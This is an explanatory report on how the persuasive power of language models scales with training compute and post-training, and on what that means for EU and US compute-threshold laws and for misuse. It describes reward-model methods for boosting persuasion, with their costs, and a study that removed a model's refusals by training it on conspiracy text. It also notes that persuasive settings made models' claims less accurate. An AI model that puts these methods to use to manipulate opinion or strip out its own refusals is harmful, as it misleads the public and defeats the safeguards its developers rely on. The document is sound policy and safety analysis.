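# What weak persuasion scaling means for compute thresholds and misuse risk

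## Training compute, compute thresholds and the measurement of persuasion

Persuasion scaling is the relationship between the amount of computation used to train an AI language model and the model's ability to change people's opinions. In experiments on people, models trained with far more computation were only modestly more persuasive, and tuning made a small model as persuasive as a much larger one. This matters for law because the European Union and several US states single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. It also matters for misuse because people who could never afford to build a large model can use a small one.

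### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Training adjusts those numbers through calculations that are almost all multiplication and addition of numbers with a fractional part. Each such step is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP when it runs for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second.

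Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) explain where the 6 comes from in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. It then works backwards through the model to find how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, 4N. That makes about 6N per token, and 6ND for the whole text. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number used per token.

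Take Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that features in the persuasion experiments. It has 8 billion parameters, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, list its training text at 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The token count is slightly uncertain. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 15.6 trillion for the largest model in the family and "about 15T" for the text collection as a whole. Using 15 trillion gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, reports for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The 4% difference doesn't matter here because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. By the same formula, the largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly fifty times as much.

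A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for AI developers, accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. One of its worked examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At half the rated speed, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the compute used for Llama-3.1-8B. Heim and Koessler assume an optimistic rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, at which the run would cost roughly $670,000, excluding staff and failed attempts.

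In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text across trillions of tokens. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and usually takes much less compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter Llama took about 1% of the compute of its pre-training. However, they put post-training at about 20% of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for reasoning. The gains from post-training can be large relative to the compute it uses. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can match the effect of a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute.

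Persuasion post-training is post-training aimed specifically at making a model more persuasive. One form uses a reward model, a second model that scores each candidate reply by its predicted effect on the listener's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues had the persuading model draft at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the participant the one with the highest score. Most of that extra computation happens at inference, while the model is in use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how governments might regulate inference, existing threshold regimes base duties on training compute alone.

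Tuning a model this way requires access to it. Meta published the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and alter it without Meta's involvement. Open-weight models are often small enough to run on a laptop. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and watch for abuse.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP and set by law or policy, above which a model or its developer takes on extra duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Llama-3.1-8B was trained with about a thirteenth of the EU threshold. The 405-billion-parameter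 Llama was trained with nearly four times the EU threshold, which is still well below the threshold in the three states.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for models with capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, with some rules applying before training began. Because no reliable method existed for predicting which models would be dangerous, one option it suggested was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Persuasion was among the early concerns behind compute thresholds. The paper's list of capabilities that might count as dangerous included "highly persuasive, individually tailored" disinformation, along with help with biological weapons, destructive cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

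Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for basing thresholds on training compute. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and knows it before release. Outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts small firms and university groups.

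Compute thresholds rely on a connection between training compute and what a model can do. That connection comes from scaling laws, the regular pattern by which a model's errors in predicting text shrink as its training compute grows. Models that predict text better also tend to do better on a wide range of other tasks, and more capable models may do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler accept that these relationships are all loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They therefore recommend using a threshold as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look, then testing those models to decide which safeguards they need. They add that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

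Erben and colleagues are more cautious still. They argue that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers have moved effort into post-training and inference. They also find that compute helps to predict average performance across many tasks but is not a reliable guide to any single one, such as persuasion. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach the same ability each year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April for the regulatory news service MLex that experts and EU governments had urged an update of the European figure, and that the Commission had not committed to one.

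### How experimenters measure persuasion

Experimenters measure persuasion by randomly assigning participants to two groups and comparing them. The treatment group talks with a model instructed to argue for some position, and the control group has no such conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, age, stubbornness and any other trait that might matter, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

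Hackenburg and colleagues ran three large experiments with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, before and after the treatment group talked with a model. Conversations had to last at least two turns and could run to ten, and they averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average opinion afterwards minus the control group's, counted in the direction the model was arguing. It is measured in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the 0–100 scale.

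Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of roughly 10 percentage points for the leading models of 2025. In an invented example of such an effect, a model argues for a rent cap to five people in each of two towns, and anyone whose support is above 50 would vote yes.

| | Control group | Treatment group | Average | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 20, 35, 45, 70, 80 | 30, 45, 55, 80, 90 | 50 → 60 | 2 of 5 → 3 of 5 |
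| Town 2 | 10, 30, 35, 85, 90 | 20, 40, 45, 95, 100 | 50 → 60 | 2 of 5 → 2 of 5 |

The persuasive effect is 10 pp in both towns. In the first, the yes vote rises from 40% to 60% because one person was just below the line between no and yes. In the second, nobody crosses the line, so the vote doesn't change. The swing in votes can therefore be larger or smaller than the shift in average opinion, depending on how many people are close to undecided.

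Real elections differ from these experiments. People vote for parties and candidates, seldom for single policies, and some who change their minds don't vote. Researchers also pay people to take part in experiments, which guarantees an audience. If only one voter in twenty talked to the model, an effect of 10 percentage points among those voters would move average opinion across the electorate by 0.5 points. Part of that shift would then fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month after one of the experiments.

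Hackenburg and colleagues report that telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did. This is a relative increase, which is easy to confuse with a gain in percentage points. The effect rose from 8.34 to 10.60 percentage points, a gain of a little over 2 points.

Gains of that size take very large samples to detect because people's opinions differ so much to begin with. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about ±2.6 pp with 1,000 people per group and about ±0.8 pp with 10,000. Adjusting for what each person thought beforehand narrows it. A study with a few hundred participants can therefore be large enough to show that a model persuades people but too small to show which of two models is more persuasive.

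### The two arguments

Hackenburg and colleagues began with two concerns. If persuasiveness rises steeply with model size, persuasive power will be concentrated among the few who control the largest models. If tuning can make a small open-weight model highly persuasive, many more people can use AI to manipulate opinion. Weak scaling reduces the first concern but strengthens the second.

Argument A is about the law:

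1. A model's persuasive effect rises little with its training compute.
2. Persuasion post-training can bring a small model level with a much larger one at low cost.
3. Legislators set compute thresholds in order to catch persuasion risk, and rely on compute as the sign of it.
4. So compute thresholds miss persuasion risk.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Researchers can test them with experiments like those just described and an estimate of the resources that tuning requires. Premise 3 is about the purpose of a rule, which no experiment can settle. The relevant evidence is the wording of the laws and the reasons people gave for them.

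Argument B is about misuse. It concerns low-resource actors, meaning people or groups with little money, staff or hardware who cannot train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day):

1. Persuasive models are now cheap to obtain and run.
2. Lack of persuasive skill was what held low-resource actors back.
3. So the threat from low-resource actors grows.

Both premises are empirical, and neither depends on the purpose of any rule. The first concerns prices, hardware and measured effects. The second concerns the history of influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to change what a target public thinks or does. Persuasion experiments cannot test the second premise, because the researchers supply the audience.

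## How persuasive effect depends on training compute and on later tuning

The first premise of argument A is that a model's persuasive effect rises little with its training compute. The best evidence comes from two projects that share several researchers. People read a short message that a model had written in one project, and talked with a model for several minutes in the other.

### Single messages

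In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 150–250 words on ten American policy issues, including immigration, healthcare and criminal justice. They recruited 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. Some read one of these messages, others read a human-written message, and a control group gave their opinions without reading anything. The study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

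To compare models by size, the researchers had to keep other differences small. They gave every open-weight model the same general instruction-following fine-tuning, with no examples chosen for persuasion. They also included two leading commercial models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus, as their developers supplied them.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. The effect rose by 1.26 points (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so doubling the parameter count added about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten added about 2.9. Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion therefore raises the effect as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. The researchers call this pattern "sharply diminishing returns".

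Claude-3-Opus and Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. That comparison is weaker evidence than the trend across all 24 models. Each model contributed only about 30 messages, and some messages were much more persuasive than others, so a test between two models could easily miss a difference of a point or two.

Persuasive effect rises by 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but compute thresholds are set in operations. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If D stays fixed, ten times the compute allows ten times the parameters, so the slope is also 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. If D grows in proportion to N, ten times the compute allows only about three times the parameters, and the slope falls to roughly 1.5 points.

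To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored the messages for length, readability, emotional and moral language, and "task completion", meaning whether a message was coherent, stayed on the assigned issue and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasiveness. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 on it had no estimated effect. After the researchers adjusted for task completion, the association between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of written messages to reach a ceiling soon.

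This explanation is plausible but tentative. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, and task completion rises so closely with model size that data from 24 models isn't enough to cleanly separate their effects. The explanation also concerns persuasion by a single message, which may mostly require staying coherent and on topic. In a conversation, the model has to answer objections as they come up, which leaves more room for a capable model to outperform an adequate one.

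### Conversations

In their later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations with 19 models. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the difference was 3.60 points.

To measure the effect of compute, the researchers compared 17 models without any persuasion post-training. Training compute ranged from 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for Qwen1.5-0.5B to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, about 64,000 times as much. Ten of these were open-weight models that the researchers fine-tuned identically on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The other seven had their developers' own post-training.

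| Models | Change in effect per tenfold compute (95% interval) | Change per year if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | +1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13) | +1.1 pp |
| Ten with identical tuning | +1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25) | +1.3 pp |
| Seven with developers' own tuning | +0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) | +0.2 pp |

The ten models with identical tuning give the cleanest test of compute's effect, because differences in post-training can't explain differences in their persuasiveness. Their slope is close to the slope for all models pooled, and the intervals for both are well above zero, so more compute does make models more persuasive.

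The result for the seven developer-tuned models is much less informative. Its interval runs from a loss of more than a point to a gain larger than the pooled estimate, so it fits both no growth and ordinary growth. The compute figures are also partly guesswork. Developers of closed models seldom publish them, so the researchers relied on estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and on remarks by industry insiders. One table in their supplement lists GPT-4o at about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the figure in the main paper.

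A straight line may also overstate how much the largest models gain from more compute. Among the ten models with identical tuning, the effect rose from 1.24 points for Qwen1.5-0.5B to 5.44 for Qwen1.5-7B, a gain of 4.2 points for 23 times the compute. It rose by only another 3.3 points between Qwen1.5-7B and the 405-billion-parameter Llama, for 217 times the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 3.1 points in the lower range and 1.4 in the upper.

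Task completion could explain part of the steep early rise. About 11% of the people assigned to Qwen1.5-0.5B dropped out before giving a final opinion, compared with 3% of the control group, which suggests that many of the model's conversations went badly. When the researchers tested a curve against the straight line for these ten models, the curve predicted slightly better, but not by enough to prefer it.

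None of this amounts to a plateau. The pooled slope can be written as:

persuasive effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(C)

Here C is training compute and a is a constant. If the compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year, log₁₀(C) grows by about 0.70 a year, and the effect grows by 1.59 × 0.70 ≈ 1.1 percentage points a year. The effect grows linearly over time as long as compute keeps growing at this rate, even though each additional unit of compute adds less to it.

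Five years of such growth would add about 5.6 points to the 10.6 that Hackenburg and colleagues take as the level of frontier models in 2025. They doubt that the trend can continue indefinitely, because investment in computing may slow and there may be a psychological limit to how far people can be persuaded. The projection also goes beyond the data, since the newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025.

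Whether the slope is small depends on which models are compared. The pooled slope implies that a model exactly at the EU threshold is only 1.8 points ahead of Llama-3.1-8B. Premise 1 is therefore sound for models on either side of a legal threshold at a given date, but it is less reassuring about frontier models several years apart.

### Equal compute, different post-training

Models with the same training compute can differ in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believe are equal in scale and differ only in post-training. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive (95% interval 2.91 to 4.09). Based on the pooled slope of persuasion against compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to get the same gain from scale.

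The supplement contains a second case of this kind, the open-weight model Qwen1.5-72B. The version that the researchers fine-tuned for ordinary conversation moved opinion by 6.26 points, and the version that Alibaba, the model's developer, tuned for chat moved it by 8.68. Both versions started from the same pre-training, and the 95% intervals don't overlap.

Post-training can also outweigh a large difference in compute. Grok-3 had an estimated twelve times the compute of GPT-4o, so the pooled slope implies it should be about 1.7 points more persuasive. In the experiment, Grok-3 scored 9.05 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.76, a 2.7-point difference in GPT-4o's favor.

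The researchers could not see how OpenAI or Alibaba had post-trained their models. Either company could have made a model more persuasive without intending to, for example by tuning it to offer more facts.

Newer models show similar differences between developers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, run in August 2025, the models argued for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition and against raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The table gives the change in the share of people who agreed with the model's position, not the change in average opinion.

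| Model | College tuition | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | +22.4 pp | +15.9 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +20.9 pp | +14.1 pp |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | +19.0 pp | +11.7 pp |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +18.8 pp | +12.7 pp |

A second experiment in November 2025 tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Across the two experiments, Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's the least. Chen and colleagues note that xAI had reported a score of 50.7% for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about twice that of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier. Grok 4 was still the weakest persuader, so exam results are a poor guide to persuasiveness.

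Chen and colleagues argue that recent gains in general capability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness, which is harder to reconcile with premise 1. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, they had found no significant difference between an AI model and human-made campaign material. In August 2025, conversations with the four models raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

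This is good evidence that models have become more persuasive over time, but it doesn't show why, because developers changed compute, training data and post-training together. For anyone worried about the next generation of models, the total increase may matter more than its source. But how well a law based on compute can address persuasion depends on how much of the increase came from compute.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

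Premise 2 of argument A is that persuasion post-training can bring a small model level with a much larger one at low cost. The main test is the method that Hackenburg and colleagues built around a reward model. It had three steps:

1. They gathered 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, with each participant's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given turn and predict its eventual effect on the participant's opinion. This became the reward model.
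3. In new conversations, the reward model chose which of the persuading model's candidate replies the participant saw at each turn, from 12 drafts in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

This selection leaves the persuading model's own parameters unchanged, so it also works with closed models.

Some simple statistics show what the gain depends on. Suppose that the candidate replies vary in their true effect with a standard deviation of s, following a bell curve. The best of 12 is then on average 1.63s better than a typical reply. A reward model can't identify the best reply with certainty. If its scores have a correlation of r with the true effects, the expected gain per reply is:

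gain ≈ 1.63 × r × s

Drafting 20 candidates instead of 12 raises the multiplier only to 1.87, so the gain depends mostly on how much the drafts differ and how well the reward model predicts people's reactions.

The second experiment compared this method with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Participants talked with models under each combination:

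| Model | No persuasion tuning | Fine-tuning only | Reward model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 pp | 6.72 pp | 8.97 pp | 9.07 pp |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 pp | 7.81 pp | 9.76 pp | 9.93 pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 pp | not tested | 8.40 pp | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.44 pp | not tested | 11.50 pp | not tested |

The reward model added 2.32 points across the two Llama models and 3.04 points for the small one alone, a relative increase of 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint of the paper that this made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. It was also more persuasive than the untuned 405-billion-parameter Llama, which took about fifty times as much compute to train.

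The table also shows that the larger Llama was still ahead after the same tuning, at 9.76 points against 8.97, although the gap had narrowed from 1.7 points to 0.8. The tuned small model matched a leading model from the previous summer, but in the same experiment it was about 2.5 points behind GPT-4.5, the most persuasive model available.

The method produced much smaller gains for the developer-tuned models, which already had extensive post-training, averaging 0.63 points across the two experiments that tested them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, which would give the reward model less variation to choose from (a smaller s in the formula). If so, this kind of tuning does more to help weaker models catch up than to push the strongest ones further ahead.

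The gains could also be larger with a better design. All the candidate replies at a given turn came from the same instructions, such as "tell stories" or "present facts". The researchers expect that choosing among replies with different instructions would work better, because the replies would vary more.

### What the tuning cost

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that actors with limited computing resources could train and deploy highly persuasive models this way. That holds for the small Llama itself, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which by the main paper's estimate took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU threshold. The system that matched GPT-4o therefore combined an 8-billion-parameter model with a tuned GPT-4o that selected among the smaller model's drafts.

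The researchers didn't test a small open-weight reward model, so it is unknown whether one could do the same job. In the formula above, a weaker reward model has a smaller r, which reduces the gain. Anyone who copied the published method exactly would have to train the reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the company can refuse or examine the work.

They would also need the conversations. The researchers have kept the raw logs private to protect participants, so another team would have to collect its own. The paper says only that participants, whom they recruited through the online platform Prolific, received a fixed fee. It does not give the amount. A rough estimate is still possible:

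56,283 conversations × 9 minutes ≈ 8,400 hours

At an assumed £10 an hour, that comes to about £84,000. If the questionnaires before and after took as long as the conversations, the total would be nearer £170,000. The platform's commission, staff time and OpenAI's charges would be extra.

This cost is small next to that of a frontier model, at roughly 3% of the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A government, a political party or a large company could easily pay it. A lone activist or a small group of fraudsters probably couldn't, and would also need people able to run a large experiment.

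There are reasons to expect the price to fall. Collecting the data is a one-off cost, and the same reward model can then serve any number of conversations and work with different persuading models. If someone leaked or published a good reward model, later users would pay nothing for the data. Training on fewer conversations might also be enough, but the researchers didn't measure how the gain changes with the amount of data. So "low cost" in premise 2 is right by the standards of AI developers, but these experiments don't show that someone with almost no money could afford the method.

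### Fine-tuning on persuasive examples

Supervised fine-tuning would take fewer resources, because it needs no reward model and no extra drafts during the conversation. But in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, it added only 0.26 points across the two Llama models (95% interval −0.17 to 0.69). That interval rules out an effect close to the reward model's 2.32 points.

The choice of examples may be part of the reason. To find persuasive conversations, the researchers predicted each participant's final opinion from their first opinion, politics, age and other traits, and kept the quarter of conversations in which opinion had moved furthest beyond the prediction. But a person can move further than expected either because the argument was good or because they were open to it that day, and a model that imitates these conversations learns from both kinds of conversation.

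Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that fine-tuning made a model more persuasive. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused instructions to be persuasive, so they first trained it on text from conspiracy websites, which overrode the refusals. They then trained it on a collection of persuasive arguments from Anthropic, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other.

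They assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten divisive questions. The texts came from the model after one of the three stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. The differences between groups are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium:

- Training on persuasive arguments made the model more persuasive than conspiracy training alone, by 0.30.
- Training on pairs of arguments added almost nothing further, at 0.03.
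- GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, at −0.01.

The most important difference from the earlier null result is the model each study used as its baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with ones that could already hold an ordinary conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues compared theirs with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites. That training may have made the model worse at arguing a case, so some of the 0.30 could come from repairing that damage.

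The training material and the task differed too. Anthropic's collection contains arguments for stated claims and records readers' agreement before and after reading them, whereas the earlier team's examples were whole conversations between a model and a participant. Writing one persuasive text may be easier to learn than steering a discussion over several turns. Dalmiere and colleagues also trained on their persuasive examples for ten passes, compared with three in the earlier study.

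Chance may also explain some of the gap. With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error on a simple comparison of two groups is roughly ±0.2 standard deviations. The set-up may also be a poor measure of persuasion, because GPT-4 had no detectable effect here, while a much larger experiment had found that messages from GPT-4-Turbo shifted American opinion. None of the three comparisons that Dalmiere and colleagues planned was between the tuned model and GPT-4. The study makes cheap fine-tuning look more promising than it did in 2025, but it doesn't show that a small model caught up with a large one.

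### Instructions, facts and accuracy

Writing better instructions takes fewer resources than any other method, since it requires no data or training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, almost exactly as much as the reward model added for the Llama models. Compared with simply asking the model to be persuasive, asking it to draw out the participant's own views before arguing reduced the effect by 1.53 points, and asking it to appeal to their moral values reduced it by 0.78. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

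The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this pattern. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure called information density. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among all the conditions they tested.

However, instructions give little support to premise 2, because the owner of a large model can use them too. In the last experiment, the strongest persuaders, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, gained more from the factual instructions than the older GPT-4o did. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with these instructions and fewer than ten with the others.

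Factual instructions also don't work for every model. Chen and colleagues used the same instructions in their August 2025 experiment and found no overall benefit. The persuasive effect rose by 0.7 to 1.8 points for Claude, Gemini and Grok, but fell from 17.1 points to 12.7 for GPT-4.1. Their experiment covered only two issues, so the average benefit across hundreds of issues may still be real. But finding out whether the instructions help a particular model requires testing that model on people.

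The gains in persuasion often came with a loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. The share fell in several of the conditions that made models more persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
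|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 pp | −2.2 pp |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.26 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |

The factual instructions also made the models' claims less accurate. With them, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

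False claims don't appear to be what persuades people. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama to use made-up information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points with no gain in persuasion. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. The more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model told to produce many facts runs short of true ones that support its side. In principle, then, a developer could make a model both persuasive and accurate, though someone running a deceptive campaign would have little reason to try.

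Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive from their settings, then measured an actual effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points. The selected conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations. The 6.5-point gain over the average conversation matches what the pooled slope would predict from about 12,000 times more training compute, though some of the gain came from choosing the most persuasive models.

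## What compute thresholds in law catch and miss

Premise 3 of argument A is that legislators set compute thresholds to catch persuasion risk and use compute as the sign of it. The laws only partly support this. In the EU, developers of models above the threshold must assess several risks, including large-scale manipulation, but the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models in general. California and New York left persuasion out of the harms their laws address.

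### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its developer must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. At the higher level, developers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

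Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, places a model in the higher level if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, and may argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end.

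The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the Commission has to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of users. Persuasiveness isn't on the list, although a persuasion experiment could serve as evidence of a model's capabilities.

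A small persuasive model probably would not qualify. An 8-billion-parameter model that argues as well as GPT-4o still trails it in most other skills, so its overall capabilities are not equivalent. The better legal argument would rest on the word "impact", since a model could have a large impact by changing many people's opinions. That argument would work only if the model reached a large audience and the Commission knew it existed. If a group ran a tuned model covertly on its own hardware, there would be no registered users to count.

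The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. Recital 110, in the explanatory text before the Act's articles, mentions democratic processes and disinformation. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, explicitly names harmful manipulation. A developer above the threshold therefore has to consider persuasion.

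But the threshold is meant more generally "to capture the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Recital 111 calls for thresholds that are strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Persuasion is relevant only as one of the risks associated with advanced models, so the rationale in these texts does not depend on compute predicting persuasiveness in particular.

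### People who modify a model

Someone who makes a small model more persuasive usually starts from a model another company trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which took 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a third is 2.5 × 10²³. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations comes nowhere near that. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 9,000 conversations and went through them three times. If each conversation runs to 3,000 tokens, the 6ND formula gives:

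6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (9,000 × 3,000 × 3) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is about 64,000 times too little. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives a fixed threshold for general-purpose models, a third of 10²³ FLOP, which is more than 8,000 times the compute used in the fine-tuning.

Compute thresholds are even further from catching the use of a reward model to select replies, because selection doesn't change the small model's parameters and so adds nothing to its training compute. The reward model is itself a modified GPT-4o, but the modification would count only if it used more than a third of GPT-4o's training compute. That third is estimated at about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold itself.

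The Commission set the one-third rule high so that ordinary businesses could adapt models without taking on a developer's paperwork. Most fine-tuning is harmless, and a rule strict enough to cover 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would also cover hobbyists. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

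### California and New York

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold to American policy. It required developers of models above the threshold to notify the federal government, share safety test results and report how they protected their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states then adopted the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve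 at least one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

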